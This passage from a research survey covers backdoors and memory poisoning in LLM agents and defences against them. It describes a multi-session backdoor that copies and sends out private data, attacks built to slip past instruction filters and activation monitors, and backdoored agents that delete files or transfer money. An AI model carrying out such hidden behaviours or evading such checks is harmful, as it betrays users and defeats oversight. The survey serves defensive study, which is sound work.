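where $\delta$ gives the next state and $\lambda$ the action to take. In their main example, a trigger appears once, in the user's first request, and the agent saves a note that the attack is ready to collect data. In a later session with access to files, the agent copies the target information into memory and changes the note to say that it is ready to send. In a session with network access, it sends the information out. If the tool it needs is missing, it leaves the note alone and waits.

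Each training example covered one of these steps within a single session, so none contained a complete attack. The memory connects the steps. Text also carried over between steps in *BackdoorAgent*, but it lasted only for a single task.

The complete attack, spread over five sessions, succeeded in 72% of runs on Qwen2.5-7B, 83% on Llama 3.1 8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-14B and 95% on Ministral-3-14B. In OpenClaw, with controlled tools, it succeeded in 85% of runs on each of the two Qwen models. Success rates varied more for more complicated programs. One that had to discard an outdated record and collect it again succeeded in 26% to 91% of runs.

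On Llama, each step succeeded at least 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the correct memory at its start. That would suggest a success rate of about 96% for the full attack, but the actual rate was 83%. The model probably makes small mistakes in its own notes that later steps can't recover from, though the two tests also used different sampling settings, which may explain part of the gap. Replacing the training examples for one step with harmless ones reduced that step's success to zero and left most of the other steps working.

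Without the trigger, the models performed some of the attack's actions in up to 7% of runs in the main test and up to 10% in OpenClaw, which gives a tester some chance of noticing the backdoor. The backdoor also lowered Llama's score on a shopping benchmark from 55 to 42.

The combination has weaknesses that neither attack has alone. Clearing the memory resets the attack, although the backdoored model can start it again when it next encounters the trigger. Replacing the model leaves a note that means nothing to the new one. But the note can be just a status and some saved data, with no command, so a filter that looks for instructions might miss it. The researchers didn't test defences or further training, so whether this backdoor would survive a developer's fine-tuning is unknown.

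### Telling the agent to be careful

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups defences by whether they apply when the agent writes a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before it acts on one. The simplest defence at the writing stage is to instruct the agent not to save memories from outside documents.

Pulipaka and colleagues found that defensive instructions worked very unevenly. For memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, a simple instruction reduced the rate of false memories from 89% to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro but only from 99% to 97% on GPT-5.4. An automatically optimised instruction reduced the rate to zero on GPT-5.4 and to 6% on Kimi K2.6, but the rate on Kimi rose to 65% when the attacker adapted the attack's wording to that instruction. With either instruction, the models still saved memories when users directly asked them to.

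Yang and colleagues tested three prompt defences that repeated the user's task or warned the agent about outside text. The attack success rate stayed above 60% with each defence, only about 10 to 15 percentage points lower than without one. One likely reason is that these defences mark web content as untrusted, but the agent retrieves the planted instruction from its own memory.

Detection looks more promising. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations distinguished documents containing an attack from clean ones with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It needed as few as 125 training documents. The researchers didn't report how it performs against an attacker who tries to evade it, and using it requires access to the model's activations.

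### Recording where each memory came from

A false memory may look just like a true one, so a defence that checks only the wording can fail. Another defence records the source of each memory entry and limits what untrusted entries can do.

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* with ClawTrojan, a benchmark of 339 attacks and 23 clean or borderline tasks in OpenClaw-style workspaces. Each attack consists of several steps that look harmless individually. For example, a project note requires a diagnostic section in release reports, and another file later defines that section as text from the user's private notes. When the user asks for a report, the agent puts private text in a shared document.

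With no defence, 95.5% of the attack steps succeeded on GPT-5.4. This rate is high partly because the researchers ran each attack on GPT-5.4 when building the benchmark and repaired it if it failed. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, which wasn't part of that check, 88% of the steps still succeeded, so the weakness isn't limited to GPT-5.4. The best existing defence they tried reduced the rate on GPT-5.4 only to 74%.

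DASGuard, the defence proposed in the same paper, tracks the source of every piece of text. When the agent is about to write to a sensitive file, DASGuard removes any text that resembles an instruction unless a trusted source authorised it. It also blocks risky actions that depend on such text. DASGuard reduced the attack success rate to 15.8%. Without the source labels, the rate was 92.7%, so nearly all of the benefit came from knowing the text's origin.

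DASGuard also interfered more with legitimate work. It wrongly disrupted 13% of the 92 clean steps in the test (about 12), compared with 1.1% (one) for the undefended agent. The researchers suggest asking the user about borderline cases, which would replace some of these errors with interruptions. They haven't tested the defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

Ma and colleagues' defence, ZoneClaw, lets the agent save untrusted claims but stops it from acting on them. It divides memory into fixed rules from the user, trusted working notes and untrusted claims. One process reads outside content and can write only to the untrusted part. Other processes plan and carry out tasks without seeing that part. A gatekeeper can promote a claim to the trusted notes only after checking it against information the attacker couldn't edit.

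Successful attacks fell from 372 to 6 out of 480 trials, and the agent still completed the user's task in 458. No attack succeeded in 30 further trials with attackers who adapted to the defence. These results are better than DASGuard's, but they come from different attacks, so the two can't be compared directly. The tests covered four scenarios. The prototype keeps its processes apart with separate prompts and tool permissions, not through the operating system, so an attacker who took control of the machine could presumably get around it.

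### When the record of origin is wrong

When an agent rewrites a memory, it can erase the evidence of where the memory came from. If it summarises a malicious page and saves the summary, a simple system will record the agent as the author. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites a proof that defences based on an entry's content and history can fail in this way. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) passes distrust from a source to anything derived from it. It also scores each entry's origin and content separately and uses the lower score, so confident wording alone can't make a false entry trusted. *MemLineage* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions and blocks sensitive ones whose justification traces back to an untrusted memory.

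A cryptographic signature can prove which component wrote a memory entry, but as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, it doesn't prove that the entry is true. If an attacker takes over a plugin with permission to write to memory, the plugin's false entries will carry valid signatures.

The stateful backdoor could cause a similar problem. The agent writes the backdoor's notes itself, and in the experiments the trigger came from the user's request, which DASGuard treats as a trusted source. A defence that checks only for outside instructions might therefore allow every step. Checking whether private data is about to leave the system would be more likely to catch the last step, but nobody appears to have tested either kind of defence against this attack.

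## Finding a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

There are far too many possible inputs for a tester to find the trigger by trying them all. The shortest trigger that Cui and colleagues used for P-Trojan was three tokens long. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size their Qwen models use, allows about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ strings of that length. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than a century. Their ten-token trigger is one of more than $10^{51}$ possible strings.

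A search may be able to set off a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* made backdoors respond more precisely to their triggers, and an attacker can get the same effect by including near matches to the trigger, paired with normal answers, in the poisoned data.

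The trigger also doesn't have to be a single string. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), researchers have built backdoors triggered by small strings scattered through a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model. An agent's trigger can be in a web page or a customer record, so a tester would have to vary the agent's environment as well as the user's request.

Testers can cover topics more easily than strings, but topic triggers are harder to spot. *Lethe* (2025) puts virtual prompt injection (VPI) in a class of "triggerless" attacks, which respond to the meaning or structure of a request. The name is a bit misleading, since the meaning or structure acts as the trigger, but it fits the tester's problem of having no inserted string to find. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) points out that inserted trigger words can look out of place, while triggers based on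 meaning blend into legitimate requests. The search also gets much larger if the attacker requires two conditions at once, since 1,000 topics make almost 500,000 pairs.

Most detection methods therefore look for some other sign of the backdoor, in the training data, the agent's actions, or the model's weights and activations.

### Screening the training data

Boisvert and colleagues ran their poisoned recordings through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. In each table cell, the left figure is the percentage of poisoned samples the guardrail caught, and the right figure is the percentage of clean samples it flagged by mistake.

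| Guardrail | Direct poisoning, web | Direct poisoning, tool use | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

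No guardrail caught more than 7.8% of the directly poisoned samples. The one that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the clean tool-use data, because the benchmark's ordinary tasks are full of addresses and credit card details. A developer who deleted everything it flagged would lose more than half the clean data and most likely raise the share of poisoned samples.

The researchers attribute the failure to guardrails judging inputs and outputs in isolation. Sending a customer's details to another server can be a normal part of a shop's work, so a guardrail can identify an unrequested transfer only by checking it against the rest of the task.

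AprielGuard did much better on the environment-poisoned web data, catching 69.3% of samples with no false alarms. These samples contain an open command to the agent as well as a harmless-looking trigger, which probably made them easier to recognise. However, the tool-use samples also contain a command, and AprielGuard caught only 9.7% of those. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard caught none of the environment-poisoned samples, and the researchers think the injected text interfered with the guardrails themselves.

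Boisvert and colleagues calculate that 372 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples would remain after AprielGuard's screening. (A detection rate of exactly 69.3% would leave 381.) They compare this with the 225 samples that were enough for a backdoor in their direct poisoning experiment. But 225 was the smallest number that had any effect, and the near-perfect attack used 454. Training on the remaining samples would probably create a backdoor, though perhaps not a reliable one, but nobody tested this by training a model on the screened data.

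For tool use, the researchers estimate that GPT-OSS-Safeguard would miss 158 of 200 poisoned samples, more than the 100 that had produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 97%. This estimate counts a sample as caught only if the guardrail flagged the right turn in the conversation, and it often flagged a harmless message containing personal details instead. A developer who discarded every recording with a flag would probably remove more of the poisoned samples, along with about half of the clean recordings.

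Listing every outside address in the recordings is simpler than the four guardrails and might work better. In all the directly poisoned τ-Bench recordings, the agent sends data out through a tool it would rarely need for shop work, so a developer who read the list might notice the attacker's address. The study didn't test this. The check also wouldn't catch an agent that has learned to prefer one legitimate translation service, or a VPI attack that only slants an answer. Quality filtering had mixed results against such VPI attacks.

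### Watching the agent at work

The same study tested two guardrails, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, on the running agents. Each guardrail read every observation and action and ended the task if it found something suspicious. In the main tool-use tests, the ASR stayed at 100% with either guardrail. For web agents with directly poisoned training data, it fell from 100% to 94% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian. For environment poisoning, it was 92% without a guardrail, 85% with LlamaFirewall and 93% with Granite Guardian.

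LlamaFirewall helped most on airline tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned its backdoor on retail tasks, cutting the ASR from 55% to 37%. The guardrail didn't help against the more reliable backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, where the ASR on the same tasks was 98% without it and 99% with it.

Another approach looks for unusual patterns of activity and ignores the content. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) described each run of an agent with 51 numbers, such as the time between steps, the variety of tools and the size of outputs, then trained a classifier to separate normal runs from malicious ones. The data came from about 200 agent runs on each of six models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

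A classifier trained and tested on the same model was right 92.7% of the time. On the other five models it was right 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. Timing varied most between models, and some of that variation may come from the companies' servers rather than the models.

Telling a single classifier which model had produced each run raised its accuracy to 90.6%. Sanna recommends this, but most of the improvement came from training on runs from all six models together, which gave 89.8% without the model's name. The test set had about 240 runs, so the difference is only about two runs.

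These results are weak evidence about backdoors in weights, which Sanna excluded. The malicious runs came from agents with a few malicious examples in their context or with tampered tools. Sanna also kept a malicious run only if at least two of its measurements differed clearly from normal, which made detection easier. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of the same attacks it later had to detect. A developer looking for an unknown backdoor has no such examples, and an agent that makes one extra tool call in a long task may not change the measurements much.

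### Comparing the weights with a clean model

Training leaves traces in the weights even when the trigger is absent. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use these traces to monitor a fine-tuned model without any examples of its backdoor. The defender first subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. For one weight matrix,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{post}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

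The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate parts and orders them by size. If $a$ is the input to this part of the network, fine-tuning has changed the output by

$$\Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (v_i \cdot a)\, u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is therefore a direction in which fine-tuning can push the model's activations, and $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly. A backdoor trained on many similar examples should push the activations in much the same direction each time, so that direction is likely to be among those with the largest $\sigma_i$. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer.

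The defender then calibrates the monitor by running the model on normal conversations and measuring the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The lowest and highest values set the normal range for that direction. The monitor flags any new conversation with a similarity outside one of these ranges, then widens that range to include it.

The monitor worked well on chat models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the time the model had answered, with false alarms on less than 1% of normal ones. An existing detector that doesn't look inside the model caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered conversations on five of the same models, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

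In the ninth setup, the monitor flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because the trigger words were common in the calibration conversations, and they got a much better result with different words. If the trigger appears during calibration, the monitor may flag it once and then treat it as normal.

Boisvert and colleagues tested the method on their backdoored agents. It flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, so it did not distinguish attacks from harmless tasks on the web.

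The researchers trace the false alarms to the calibration data. For tool use, they calibrated on 1,000 samples, mostly general tool-calling examples, so the airline tasks in the test looked abnormal. For web browsing, they used 10,000 recordings that another project had made on the same benchmark's websites, but these apparently still weren't close enough to the test data.

A short calculation helps to separate this problem from a simple shortage of data. Suppose the calibration conversations and the new one all come from the same source, $n$ in total. Each is equally likely to have the highest value in a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability $1/n$ and a record low with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most

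$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

With 20 directions per matrix, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in these experiments have between 1,100 and 1,300 directions in total. If Boisvert and colleagues used that setting, 10,000 web recordings should have kept false alarms below about 26%, so the observed 100% points to a mismatch between the recordings and the test tasks. For tool use, the limit with 1,000 samples is above 100%, so too little data could have caused some of the false alarms even without a mismatch.

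A developer could calibrate on its own agent's logs, which would match the agent's tasks far better. The study didn't try this, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 250,000 runs. The logs might also contain the trigger.

The defender also needs the weights from before the attack, which matters for a downloaded model. If the only available "original" is the poisoned model itself, subtraction cancels out the backdoor because both sets of weights contain it. Zhong and Raghunathan also analysed the fine-tuned weights without subtraction. Detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

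### Reading activations

Other detectors use only the model's activations. When Cui and colleagues tested one called BadActs on their 1.5-billion-parameter P-Trojan model, it caught 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. The trigger was a fixed string, and they tested only this one model. The result shows that a trigger designed to survive fine-tuning can still be detected, though an attacker might be able to design one that also evades detection.

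Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that simple probes could detect the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The defender builds such a probe by subtracting the model's activations on one sentence from its activations on a contrasting sentence. This gives a direction, and the probe measures how far along it the model's activations on a new input lie. The defender needs a rough idea of what the bad behaviour involves but no examples of the trigger.

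Zhong and Raghunathan built similar probes for a model whose trigger turned off its refusals. One contrasted a request for cheerful words with a request for curse words, and another contrasted usual with unusual behaviour. The probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they couldn't fully separate requests with the trigger from those without it. This shows that a probe can respond to the harmful subject of a request and miss the backdoor, though it isn't a direct retest because the model, backdoor and sentences were all different.

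Methods that learn from examples have a different weakness, since they may need many triggered requests or prior knowledge of the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of activations varies. It separated triggered requests when the data included 313 of them but failed with ten. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, and separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers and could compare prompts with and without them. They also found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the behaviour.

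### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

A working trigger is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than an unusual activation, because anyone can use it to reproduce the bad behaviour. Older methods search for a string that produces the target behaviour, but the auditor has to assume what form the trigger takes.

Microsoft's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that doesn't make that assumption. As *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes it, the scanner tries to make the suspect model repeat its poisoned training examples, because language models memorise some of their training data. It then scores possible triggers by how they change the model's outputs and the behaviour of its attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The scanner requires no prior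 knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour, and it doesn't train the model.

Recovering poisoned examples requires the model to have memorised them. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried this on a backdoor of their own, although their method could strengthen those signs. An attacker who edits the weights directly may also leave few or no examples to recover.

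A recovered trigger might not be the one the attacker planted, since other words can set off the same backdoor. This hardly matters when deciding whether to reject a model, but it matters more if the developer plans to keep the model and train it to ignore the recovered trigger.

### Looking for the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method looks for the area around a trigger. The auditor takes a clean model, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and adds up the differences between them over all layers:

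$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\lVert h_l^{\text{anchor}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert.$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is a model's activations at layer $l$ after reading prompt $x$. A large score means the suspect is doing something the anchor didn't learn. The researchers also used a version that compares only the directions of the activations.

The auditor doesn't have to include the trigger in the new prompts either. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts on a wide range of subjects, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored highest, even though those questions didn't set off the backdoor. An auditor who saw that ranking would have a good idea of where to look next.

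All eight backdoored models gave a clear signal on prompts that contained the trigger. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Finding prompts close to the trigger is harder when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because nothing is close to it in meaning. Another language model generated the 518 groups without being told there was a backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real audit.

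They then played an attacker who knows about the method and trains the suspect to stay close to the anchor. This weakened the backdoor, and the researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide it without sacrificing the behaviour. Their figures don't fully support that conclusion. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered inputs, slightly more than the 44.5% that VPI achieved on Biden in its original test. The Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. However, the attack misfired on 8% of inputs where it should have stayed hidden, which gives a tester another chance to notice it.

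### What happens with VPI

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' backdoors is effectively VPI, though not labelled as such. The model slanted its answer in favour of redistribution when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Of the four backdoors they built, this was the hardest to separate from near misses. Trigger prompts scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for near misses. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the figures were 204 and 4.

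The "vpi" model in *Watch the Weights* is a weaker test despite its name. The monitor flagged all of its triggered conversations, but the target behaviour was complying with harmful requests, and the model came from *BackdoorLLM*, whose VPI trigger is a fixed phrase. A more relevant test used models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, such as the Harry Potter books or hazardous biology. The monitor flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about the forgotten subjects, so it can sometimes detect a change that covers a whole topic.

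However, Zhong and Raghunathan first removed the forgotten subjects from the calibration conversations, which a defender can't do for an unknown topic. Haselhorst and colleagues' method has the same difficulty, and they say it fails if the hidden behaviour also occurs on inputs that are common in the ordinary prompts. Both methods use everyday requests as a baseline for normal behaviour, and everyday requests can also trigger VPI. If the trigger scenario is writing Python, thousands of ordinary prompts will almost certainly include some, and the planted behaviour may become part of the baseline. A slant about a small company is less likely to become part of the baseline, but the auditor's test prompts are also less likely to concern that company.

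Haselhorst and colleagues examined two publicly released Chinese models for unusual processing of politically sensitive topics and found a modest signal in one and a weak signal in the other. They warn that this method can't distinguish a deliberate change from any other effect of training, so even a clear signal wouldn't show that someone had planted a slant.

None of these detection studies tested a topic-triggered VPI attack on an agent that uses tools. An agent may not encounter the topic until partway through a task, so a detector that reads the model's activations only at the end of the opening prompt could run before the topic appears.

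### How many alerts are real

A detector's accuracy can look impressive in a test where half the inputs contain the trigger and still be of little use on real traffic, where triggers are rare. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that contain the trigger, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of other tasks that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

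Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks and ten of them contain the trigger. With the rates that BadActs achieved on P-Trojan, 99% detection and 10% false alarms, the detector catches

$$10 \times 0.99 \approx 10$$

of the triggered tasks and wrongly flags

$$99{,}990 \times 0.10 \approx 10{,}000$$

others. Only about one alert in 1,000 is real. If a person needed five minutes to check each alert, checking them all would take more than 800 hours.

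Improving detection from 99% to 100% would hardly change this. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alert in 100 would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. Sanna did a similar calculation for the behavioural classifier, assuming that 1% of 10,000 daily sessions were malicious, and estimated about 700 false alarms a day, with roughly one alert in nine being real. That proportion is higher mainly because Sanna assumed that attacks were 100 times as common.

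A second detector could recheck the flagged tasks. If it also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 100 false alerts would remain alongside the ten real ones. But their mistakes may well overlap, because an unusual but innocent task can look suspicious to both.

False alarms matter much less when a developer is screening training data. Of the 54,000 web samples in the environment poisoning experiment, 1,242 were poisoned. A screen that caught 99% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones would miss about 12 poisoned samples and discard about 5,300 clean ones. Most developers could accept that loss, and nobody would have to read the discarded samples. No screen tested on these recordings came close to detecting 99%.

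The developer of a running agent can also limit what an alert does by having the software ask for confirmation only when a flagged task is about to send data somewhere new or delete something. Most of the 10,000 false alarms would then not affect the user. Investigators could also look for text shared by many flagged tasks, since a fixed trigger would appear in all ten real cases. With a topic trigger, the real cases would share only a subject, and many of the false alarms could share it too.

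## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

A developer who knows a backdoor's trigger can add it to many inputs, pair each input with a normal response, and train the model on these examples. The developer can't write these examples without knowing the trigger. Clean fine-tuning uses examples that don't contain the trigger, and its results are uneven, as described earlier. Other methods try to counter an unknown trigger indirectly, and each relies on an assumption about how the backdoor works inside the model.

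### When the trigger is known

Removal can fail even when the defender knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors in each of two models with 4 billion parameters. The target behaviours were an insult, a refusal and a secret key inserted into code, each with two triggers. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR, %) after each treatment.

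| Treatment | Needs the trigger? | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69 | 65 |
| CROW | No | 5 | 63 |
| BD-VAX | No | 38 | 28 |
| Overwriting | Yes | 29 | 30 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 2 | 5 |

Overwriting means fine-tuning on ordinary requests that contain the trigger, paired with normal answers. It cut the rate of insults and refusals to 1% or less but left the rate of inserted keys at 84% to 92%, a difference that its average doesn't show. The training requests were general, while the key backdoor responded to requests for code. The model probably already answered most of the training requests normally, which left little to correct. A developer may therefore need to know both the trigger and the kind of task that sets off the backdoor.

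NEEDLE, the researchers' own method, edits the weights without any training. It averages the model's activations over responses with the trigger and over responses without it, and the difference gives a direction $b$, scaled to length 1. If $W$ is a weight matrix that writes a layer's output, the simplest edit is

$$W' = W - b\,(b^{\top} W), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad b^{\top} W' = 0.$$

After the edit, this matrix can no longer push the activations along $b$. But $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and in one test the simple edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE changes the edit to preserve four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, leaving an ASR of up to 15.5%.

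The effectiveness of CROW, the smoothing method from the experiments on virtual prompt injection (VPI), can depend heavily on the model. CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma but left most of them in Qwen. It also reduced Gemma's measured ability by about 15% and raised its rate of harmful responses by 20 points. BD-VAX makes several backdoored variants of the model, looks for parts of the network that change in all of them, suppresses those parts and then fine-tunes the model.

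### Training against a recovered trigger

A developer who can reconstruct the trigger can train the model against the reconstruction. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports success with reverse-engineered triggers on image models. Text triggers are harder to search for because words are discrete, so the search can't move from one to another in small steps.

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on backdoored Llama 2 models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. They searched for a string that had the same effect as the trigger when added to the end of a request, then trained the model to refuse harmful requests even with that string present. The real trigger was 12 tokens long. When it also came at the end of the request, training against a 12-token string cut the ASR from 91% to 7%, but training against a 3-token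 string left it at 42%. When the real trigger came at the start, the ASR stayed at 79% or more with either length. A developer doesn't normally know the trigger's length or position, and each search took at least ten hours on eight high-end processors.

ASR can also fall while the backdoor remains. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns of "trigger shifting", in which the trigger stops producing the original output and starts producing a different wrong one. The paper describes this as a flaw in gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad output less likely. This training doesn't specify what the model should do instead, so the trigger can still affect the output.

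### Pruning and internal perturbations

Fine-pruning, which dates from 2018, assumes that a backdoor relies on neurons that clean inputs hardly use. The developer runs clean inputs through the model, removes the least active neurons, and fine-tunes what is left. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original study as showing that pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against a sophisticated backdoor, but that the two together can weaken or remove some attacks. The assumption can fail, because an attacker can train the backdoor into neurons that the model needs for ordinary work.

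BEEAR, the method that Zeng and colleagues proposed, assumes that a trigger moves the model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. The developer doesn't need the trigger if it can find a perturbation $\delta$ of the activations with the same effect. Let $f_\theta(x, \delta)$ be the model's output on request $x$ when $\delta$ is added at one layer. The developer supplies a good response $y_g$ and a bad response $y_b$ for each request, and looks for

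$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x,\delta),\, y_b) - L(f_\theta(x,\delta),\, y_g)\big],$$

where the loss $L$ is small when the model is likely to give the stated response. This finds the push that best turns good behaviour into bad. The developer then holds $\delta^{*}$ fixed and trains the weights to give $y_g$ despite it, along with ordinary examples that preserve the model's abilities. The two steps alternate until the model's score on ordinary tasks settles.

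BEEAR reduced the attack success rate on eight backdoored models to below 10%, from starting rates between 47% and 99%. It took about six minutes in the comparison with string searches. One of the eight models had a copy of the *Sleeper Agents* date backdoor, and it produced unsafe code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before treatment and on none of them afterwards. But the bad responses used for that test came from a held-out part of the attacker's own dataset, which a real developer wouldn't have.

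BEEAR may also fail when the target behaviour isn't among the bad responses the developer listed. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the model to produce particular web addresses while the developer trains against general harmful content. An agent can do damage with any of its tools, so a complete list would be long. For VPI, the developer would have to think of the topic the attacker chose to slant.

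In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The backdoors again made the model comply with harmful requests, this time when triggered by a random string, a Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Treatment | String | Style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
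| None | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58 | 88 | 24 |
| Pruning | 75 | 92 | 71 |
| CROW | 76 | 91 | 77 |
| BEEAR | 8 | 59 | 16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 |

BEEAR succeeded against the string, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The pruning here set the smallest half of an adapter's weights to zero, without checking which neurons were active on clean inputs and without fine-tuning afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about fine-pruning, which includes both steps.

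### Removing one backdoor by removing another

The last row of the table shows a form of decontamination. The developer installs a "dummy" backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues expected this to work because triggers with the same purpose changed the model's activations in similar ways, especially in later layers. Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy backdoor was much less effective, so the extra safety examples can't explain the whole result.

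The method left an attack success rate of 7% or less in all three model families tested. But the developer had to know what behavior the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that produced insults didn't reliably remove one that produced harmful help.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied what determines whether removing one backdoor affects others. They worked with six models containing eight backdoors, which switched the language, changed the sentiment, changed the letter case or produced a fixed sentence. Training one away often suppressed others. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, removing the switch to German also removed the switch to French. Similar training without any trigger had no such effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the others.

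The researchers recorded how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the other backdoor directly would. The second backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high until the changes were similar enough, then fell sharply. A developer can't use this measure on an unknown backdoor because it requires inputs that contain the backdoor's trigger.

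Each trigger in that study consisted of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern, which wouldn't help against another kind of trigger. They also warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires very different changes.

### Decontamination in agents, step by step

Huang and colleagues tested decontamination on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The agents used tools for banking, office work and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. The target behaviours included deleting files, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money.

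First, the researchers planted the unknown backdoor, which they call A. They trained the model to announce that it had detected the trigger, take the malicious action and then return to the user's task. The backdoors generally worked on nearly all triggered tasks and almost never worked without the trigger.

Next, acting as the defender, they installed a known backdoor, B, with a different trigger and target behaviour. The paper describes B's response as benign, but in the experiments it came from the same list of malicious actions. B failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. The table shows what happened to A in the other 100, the basis for the paper's headline figure of 56% erased.

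| Outcome for A | Experiments | What the researchers observed with A's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's action almost never occurred |
| Rerouted | 19 | A's action almost never occurred, but the model still announced the trigger at least half the time |
| Partly survived | 10 | A result between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | A's action occurred at least half the time |

Despite the label, the old trigger produced the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" cases. This was more common when A and B had triggers of the same type, such as two languages. The model used the same announcement for both, and the researchers think that training on B attached a new action to that announcement. A never persisted in these same-type pairs.

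Even in the "erased" group, the model in some cases had stopped announcing A's trigger but still carried out B's action when the trigger appeared. A developer who stopped at this step could therefore have an agent that responds to the attacker's trigger in a new way.

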